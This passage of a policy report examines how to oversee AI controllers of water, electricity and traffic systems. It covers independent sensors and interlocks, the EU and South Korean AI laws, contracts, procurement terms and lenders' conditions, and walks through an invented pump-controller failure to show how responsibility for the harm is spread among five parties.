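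Sensor placement also matters. Pressure usually falls first in high areas and at the far ends of the pipes, so gauges there can detect trouble before it reaches most of the city. A chlorine sensor at the treatment plant's outlet detects a bad dose before the water reaches homes. A sensor at a tap may detect the bad dose hours too late, but it can reveal contamination that enters through a broken pipe.

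Sensors are much less useful against sudden failures. A voltage surge can destroy a refrigerator in less than a second, but the Accra sensors measured voltage only every two minutes. Bus times would reveal a bad signal plan at a junction within a day, but would not warn of a collision.

| What the AI controls | Independent reading | Likely warning before serious harm | Protection against sudden failure |
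|---|---|---|---|
| Pumps | Reservoir level and pressure at taps | Hours, if the reservoir starts full | Interlock at a minimum reservoir level |
| Chlorine dose | Chlorine at the outlet and at taps | Minutes to hours, depending on storage | Interlock on the pump and outlet valve |
| Electricity switching | Voltage at wall sockets | Often none | Protective relays |
| Traffic signals | Bus travel times | None for collisions | Conflict monitor |

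Sensors and interlocks have to cover different failures. If a controller keeps water pressure slightly too low in one district for months, an interlock may never act, because no single command is dangerous. Five pressure gauges and a duty engineer could detect the low pressure within a day.

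## Laws, contracts and lenders' conditions that assign responsibility

A low reading on a pressure gauge leads to a repair only if somebody has a duty to act on it. Laws, contracts and loan agreements can create that duty and settle who pays when someone neglects it. Laws on AI are new, and few governments enforce them yet. Contracts and loan conditions have a longer track record, but it comes from utilities that don't use AI.

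### Europe's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. RTR, an Austrian regulator, explains that these include AI that serves as a safety component in managing road traffic or supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The vendor must assess the risks, document the system, and build in logging and human oversight. The utility must follow the vendor's instructions, as SpringLex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* sets out, and keep the logs for at least six months.

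Vendors of AI for infrastructure check their own compliance with the EU AI Act. Only biometric systems on the Act's high-risk list may need an outside assessor, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July. Infrastructure vendors therefore have more freedom than Boeing had with the 737 MAX, when the FAA kept some of the certification work for itself.

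The high-risk category is also narrow. The duties apply only if the government has designated the operator as a "critical entity", according to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a summary of draft guidelines by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. So the same controller could be high-risk in a capital city and exempt in a small town. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives examples.

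| AI system | High-risk? | Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors traffic and adjusts the lights | Yes | It directly affects road safety |
| Analyses traffic without changing the lights | No | It only provides information |
| Predicts sewage overflows that affect drinking water | Yes | It is a safety component in water supply |
| Forecasts electricity demand | No | Other systems handle the core safety functions |
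| Warns a control room of a likely power cut | No | It is one precaution among several, and staff decide what to do |

A pump controller is harder to classify. Under the July amendment, an AI system has a safety function if its vendor intends it to prevent or reduce danger to people or property. Systems meant solely for efficiency, automation or better performance do not count. A vendor that sells a controller as a way to save electricity could therefore argue that the controller isn't high-risk, even if it can empty a reservoir.

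The Commission's traffic-light example supports the opposite conclusion, since it depends on what the system can change. But the examples come from guidelines that are still in draft, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation, according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026).

### Why Europe postponed the duties

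The EU AI Act's high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them for infrastructure to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce* (Chowdhury and Das, 2026) reports that only eight of the 27 member states had formally designated enforcement bodies, although the deadline was August 2025.

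A vendor that sells one unit of a model before December 2027 can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Public authorities that use such systems have until August 2030 to comply, according to McCann FitzGerald.

This exemption gives vendors a reason not to change their designs. It is unclear whether retraining a model on new data would count as a significant change. If it did, and the government of a fast-growing city copied the rule, vendors there would have a reason not to retrain their models, even as the city changed and the models became less accurate.

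Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the EU AI Act covers any vendor that sells in the EU, wherever it is based. The Act does not protect a utility in Dhaka that buys from a European vendor, but that utility could write a contract requiring the same documents and logs that the Act does. European operators can also do this to get the protections without telling vendors whether they are critical entities.

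### South Korea's lighter law

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. It covers "high-impact" AI, which can seriously affect life, physical safety or basic rights in certain fields. These include energy supply and drinking water production, according to the Vietnamese publication Pháp luật và Phát triển. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* describes high-impact AI more narrowly, as fully automated systems. On that reading, the law would cover closed-loop control but not a system that advises an engineer.

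South Korea requires the operator of a high-impact AI system to prepare a risk management plan, provide human oversight and keep records, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The government is deferring most investigations and fines for at least a year, with exceptions for serious harm such as deaths. During that period, a water company could ignore these requirements without penalty unless serious harm occurred. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* quotes official documents that describe the intended effect of the deferral as "identical to a regulatory moratorium".

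Even after the grace period, fines will be small, capped at 30 million won (about $20,000), according to Digital Watch's *South Korea sets the global standard for frontier AI regulation*. A utility that saves $20,000 a year by skipping safety tests would have little reason to stop, even if inspectors caught it every time.

South Korea requires large foreign AI companies without a Korean office to appoint a local representative, which gives the regulator someone to contact. This rule would be particularly useful in other countries, but it applies only above thresholds such as $6.6 million in yearly AI revenue, so it would not cover a small firm that sold one controller to one city. A country with few vendors could require a representative for any AI that controls infrastructure.

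Kazakhstan's new AI law adds duties for highly autonomous systems, according to the World Bank. This comes closer to regulating what an AI system can do without a person's approval. Little is known yet about how well any of these laws work.

### Promised regulators that did not exist

In April 2026, Chowdhury and Das, two former Bangladeshi civil servants, compared AI policies with the bodies meant to carry them out.

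| Country | What the government planned | Position they reported |
|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | Seven regulatory bodies, and an oversight committee with court-like powers | A new data authority would probably start with about a dozen officials, most with no background in machine learning |
| Ghana | A Responsible AI Office | It did not exist |
| Rwanda | A Responsible AI Office | It had not opened |
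| Indonesia | An AI Ethics Council, planned since 2020 | It did not exist |

Rwanda's policy needed an estimated $76.5 million over five years, and the government had raised $1.2 million by 2023. That was the policy's first year, so the figure is weak evidence about later funding and less informative than the missing office.

Chowdhury and Das recommend that these countries start now with one well-funded regulator, training for civil servants, government databases that can exchange data, and rules for two or three sectors. Water and electricity would be sensible choices because both often have a regulator already. That regulator could add a question about AI to its next inspection before a new office opens.

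### Using a weak law in court

A law can be useful before anyone enforces it routinely, because a resident or rival company can invoke it in court. The World Bank cites a case in Chile, where an environmental court partly revoked the permit for a $200 million Google data centre in 2024 after residents objected to its water use. Google later withdrew its application and promised an air-cooled design. In Kenya, the data protection regulator used an existing law to suspend Worldcoin, a company that scanned people's eyes.

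Most of the documents that Chowdhury and Das examine are policies and strategies, which are much harder to use in court than a statute because they usually give residents no right to sue. A law requiring utilities to keep AI logs would help a resident's lawyer more than a strategy promising trustworthy AI.

Courts also need something within their jurisdiction to act against. Chile could block a building because it was on Chilean soil. Italy fined the US company Clearview AI €20 million for its use of personal data but has not enforced the fine. In 2025, after a Nigerian tribunal upheld a $220 million fine against Meta, the company said it might leave the country.

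A foreign vendor of pump software may have no local property to seize, but the utility usually still owes it money. A contract can let the utility withhold part of each payment until the controller passes its yearly tests, which is quicker than suing the vendor abroad.

### Regulation by contract

Many countries privatised utilities before they had an experienced regulator. Some wrote the rules on prices and service into the operator's contract and let arbitrators or hired experts settle disputes, an approach called regulation by contract. Bakovic, Tenenbaum and Woolf made the case for it in *Regulation by Contract*, a 2003 World Bank paper on electricity. Investors face less risk when a contract fixes the rules for several years and leaves a new regulator little discretion.

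Since 2004, Chile has had a seven-member panel of engineers, economists and lawyers that resolves electricity disputes alongside its regulators. In a dispute over prices, the panel must choose one side's position rather than a compromise, which discourages extreme claims. A panel could use the same rule to decide how much a vendor owes for a failure. The rule would work badly for deciding what caused the failure, because both sides might be partly wrong.

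Manila's water contracts show the limits of relying on outside experts. In 1997, the Philippine government handed Manila's water supply to two companies under contracts that sent disputes to arbitration. The two sides later disagreed over whether customers should cover the companies' income tax. In 2019, arbitrators awarded one company about 7.4 billion pesos (roughly $145 million); the other had already won a smaller amount. President Rodrigo Duterte threatened the owners with criminal charges, and both companies gave up the money and accepted new contracts.

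The arbitrators could rule on who was right but could not force an elected president to pay. A dispute over a pump controller would involve far less money, so a government would have less reason to defy the experts.

Large construction contracts often name a dispute board before work starts, and both sides must follow its decision immediately, even if one plans to challenge it later. Speed matters more in an AI dispute, so a utility and its AI vendor could agree to switch to the simple controller whenever a named engineer finds a dangerous fault, and to argue about money afterwards.

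### Buying only what the utility can govern

In *Governments as Users*, a chapter of its 2026 report, the World Bank advises governments to buy only AI they can govern. The chapter is mainly about office software, but most of its advice also applies to physical equipment such as pumps. For example, a utility that has never checked a demand forecast should not start by commissioning its own control system.

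It recommends that buyers own the records that make a system useful and be able to move them. For a pump controller, these include pressure readings, settings and staff overrides. Suppose two vendors each charge $50,000 a year, but switching would cost $200,000, mostly to collect new data. Over a four-year contract, the current vendor could raise its price by almost $50,000 a year before the utility would save money by switching. If portable records cut the switching cost to $40,000, the vendor could raise its price by only about $10,000 a year.

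The bank also recommends interfaces that work with other vendors' products, limits on price rises and a right to invite new bids. Even with these terms, the utility has to keep the simple controller working as a fallback, because a new vendor may need months to install its system.

Buyers should have AI tested on local data, and the contract can require the vendor to do this. A water utility could give vendors most of a year's records and hold back several weeks, including a power cut and the hottest days. It would then compare each vendor's forecasts for those weeks with what happened. A controller is harder to test this way because its commands could have produced different pressures from those recorded, so the test also needs a simulation.

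Free pilots can undermine all these terms. While staff connect the system and correct its mistakes, it accumulates records that other vendors lack. The World Bank warns that the vendor may be "chosen in all but name" before anyone signs a formal contract. Before any pilot begins, even a free one, the utility should therefore settle who owns the data and how to end the arrangement.

The bank also argues that governments tend to pay for a system's launch and neglect its operation. It recommends a permanent team and a stable budget instead of a large project every few years. For the chlorine plant described earlier, the budget would have to cover about 280 hours of routine work a year. An agreement to buy a controller could allow the controller to command the pump only if the city funds those hours.

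Trade agreements can restrict what a regulator may demand. The World Bank notes that a growing number of them protect companies from having to disclose source code or algorithms, and it advises governments to negotiate exceptions for enforcing laws and for public purchasing. Most utility regulators could not interpret the code themselves, but after an accident they might need to hire someone who can.

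### What lenders require

The World Bank's loan agreements bind its borrowers, unlike its advice on buying AI. Most of its project loans come with environmental and social standards that took effect in 2018. The bank wrote these without AI in mind, but they require the borrower to assess dangers to the public and run a complaints procedure, so the assessment or complaints should reveal a risky AI pump controller.

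Large dams get much closer attention. The borrower must appoint independent experts to review the dam's design, construction and start of operations, and must prepare maintenance and emergency plans. A lender could require the same for closed-loop control of a city's water. If three experts each worked 20 days at $1,000 a day, the review would cost $60,000, or 0.3% of a $20 million loan.

People who believe a World Bank project has harmed them can complain to its Inspection Panel, set up in 1993. The complaint must come from at least two affected people, who must first raise the problem with the bank's staff. The panel reports to the bank's board and is independent of the managers who approved the project. If the board approves, the panel investigates whether the bank broke its own policies. It does not judge the borrower or the vendor, and it cannot order compensation.

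Complaints can have serious consequences while a loan is still open. In 2015, the World Bank cancelled its funding for a road project in Uganda after residents complained of sexual abuse by construction workers. Under rules the bank adopted in 2020, its Inspection Panel accepts complaints until 15 months after a loan closes. An AI controller that drifts in its third year could easily cause harm after that deadline.

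Suing a lender is even harder. Villagers in Gujarat sued the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank Group's private-sector lender, over a coal power plant it had helped finance. In 2019, the US Supreme Court ruled that the corporation did not have absolute immunity. Lower courts then dismissed the case because the conduct at issue took place mainly in India.

### An invented failure and five excuses

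Suppose a city-owned utility uses a development loan to buy an AI pump controller. At night, the controller lowers the pressure to reduce leaks, with a target of enough pressure to push water 10 metres high. One sensor has drifted and reads 9 metres too high, so the true pressure is only 1 metre. Some households pump water straight from the main, which pulls the pressure below zero and draws in sewage from a leaking sewer through a cracked pipe. Over the next month, 2,000 people fall ill.

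| Party | What it failed to do | How it might avoid responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Make the controller compare neighbouring sensors | Its manual required regular calibration, and its contract caps its liability at one year's fee of $60,000 |
| Operator | Calibrate the sensor | The city had frozen the technician's post |
| City | Fund the technician and repair the sewer | It had left daily operation to the utility |
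| Regulator | Measure pressure independently | Its legal powers covered water samples but not pumps |
| Lender | Ask who would maintain the sensors | The loan closed 20 months earlier, so a complaint would be five months late |

Each excuse is partly true. Responsibility was lost mainly because the utility was assigned sensor calibration in the vendor's manual, the city cut the person who could do it from its budget, and nobody had to report the gap. A yearly statement to the regulator naming the person who calibrated each sensor could have revealed the gap before the water was contaminated.

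Typhoid can take up to a month to cause symptoms, so if the vendor deletes logs after 30 days, the record of what the controller did that night may be gone before investigators look for it. Europe's six-month minimum for keeping logs would probably prevent this, but only if the law or the contract applied it to this controller.

Paying $1,000 to each person who fell ill would cost $2 million, and the vendor's capped share would cover 3% of that. Victims could try to sue the vendor themselves, since they never agreed to the cap. The EU's revised product liability law makes this easier for products sold from 9 December 2026, because it treats software as a product and does not require victims to prove negligence. Elsewhere, it is often unclear whether product liability law covers software.

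Nuclear law takes a simpler approach. International conventions make the operator of a nuclear plant liable for an accident regardless of fault, and require it to hold insurance or other funds. A water law could make the utility liable in the same way, so that sick residents would not have to work out which of five organisations made the decisive mistake. The utility could then try to recover money from the vendor under their contract.

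This has two drawbacks. Residents own the utility, so without insurance they would be compensating themselves. And a vendor that faces large claims may refuse to sell. India's 2010 nuclear law let the operator recover money from suppliers in some cases, and foreign reactor makers stayed away for years. A compromise would require the vendor to carry, say, $2 million in insurance. An insurer would also have a financial reason to ask about the sensors.

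### Shared experts and local voters

Small countries can share experts on these systems, as they already share aviation inspectors. The World Bank recommends shared centres of AI expertise for regulators, because few countries could put specialists in every agency. It cites an Alan Turing Institute study that found that even regulators in the United Kingdom lacked AI skills.

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) proposes an AI safety institute for the whole of Africa. It found that no African country had its own, and that only 26.8% of the states measured showed any concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. Its concerns include election interference, job losses and the most advanced models, so an institute built on this plan might not employ anyone who understands infrastructure such as water pumps. Utility regulators would need their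 own staff within it.

Buyers can also gain bargaining power by acting together. The World Bank suggests that governments jointly commit to buying AI that meets common standards, much as Gavi, the vaccine alliance, combines demand from poorer countries. A utility paying $60,000 a year has little influence over a vendor, but twenty such utilities buying together would spend $1.2 million a year and could insist on the same terms for logs, data and insurance.

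The main objection to outside experts and lenders is that they can impose costs on residents who can't vote them out. Segun and colleagues see Africa's history of outside domination as a reason to protect the continent's control over its own technology. Outsiders may also have their own interests. Chowdhury and Das report that Google committed $2.1 million to developing Nigeria's AI strategy, which drew on a Google report recommending cloud services that Google sells.

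But residents can hold officials to account only if they know what went wrong. After sewage entered the drinking water in Indore, the city government held many of the records that investigators needed. An outside engineer with a right to those records would give voters more power, provided the engineer's findings became public.

The objection is therefore stronger against outsiders who set prices or choose investments than against those who test equipment. Five Eastern Caribbean countries have shared a telecoms authority since 2000. Its specialists advise on licences, and each country's own authorities issue them. For an AI pump controller, a shared expert could be allowed to order an immediate switch to the fallback, since the utility can easily switch back. The local regulator could overrule the expert only if it published its reasons and named the official who decided.
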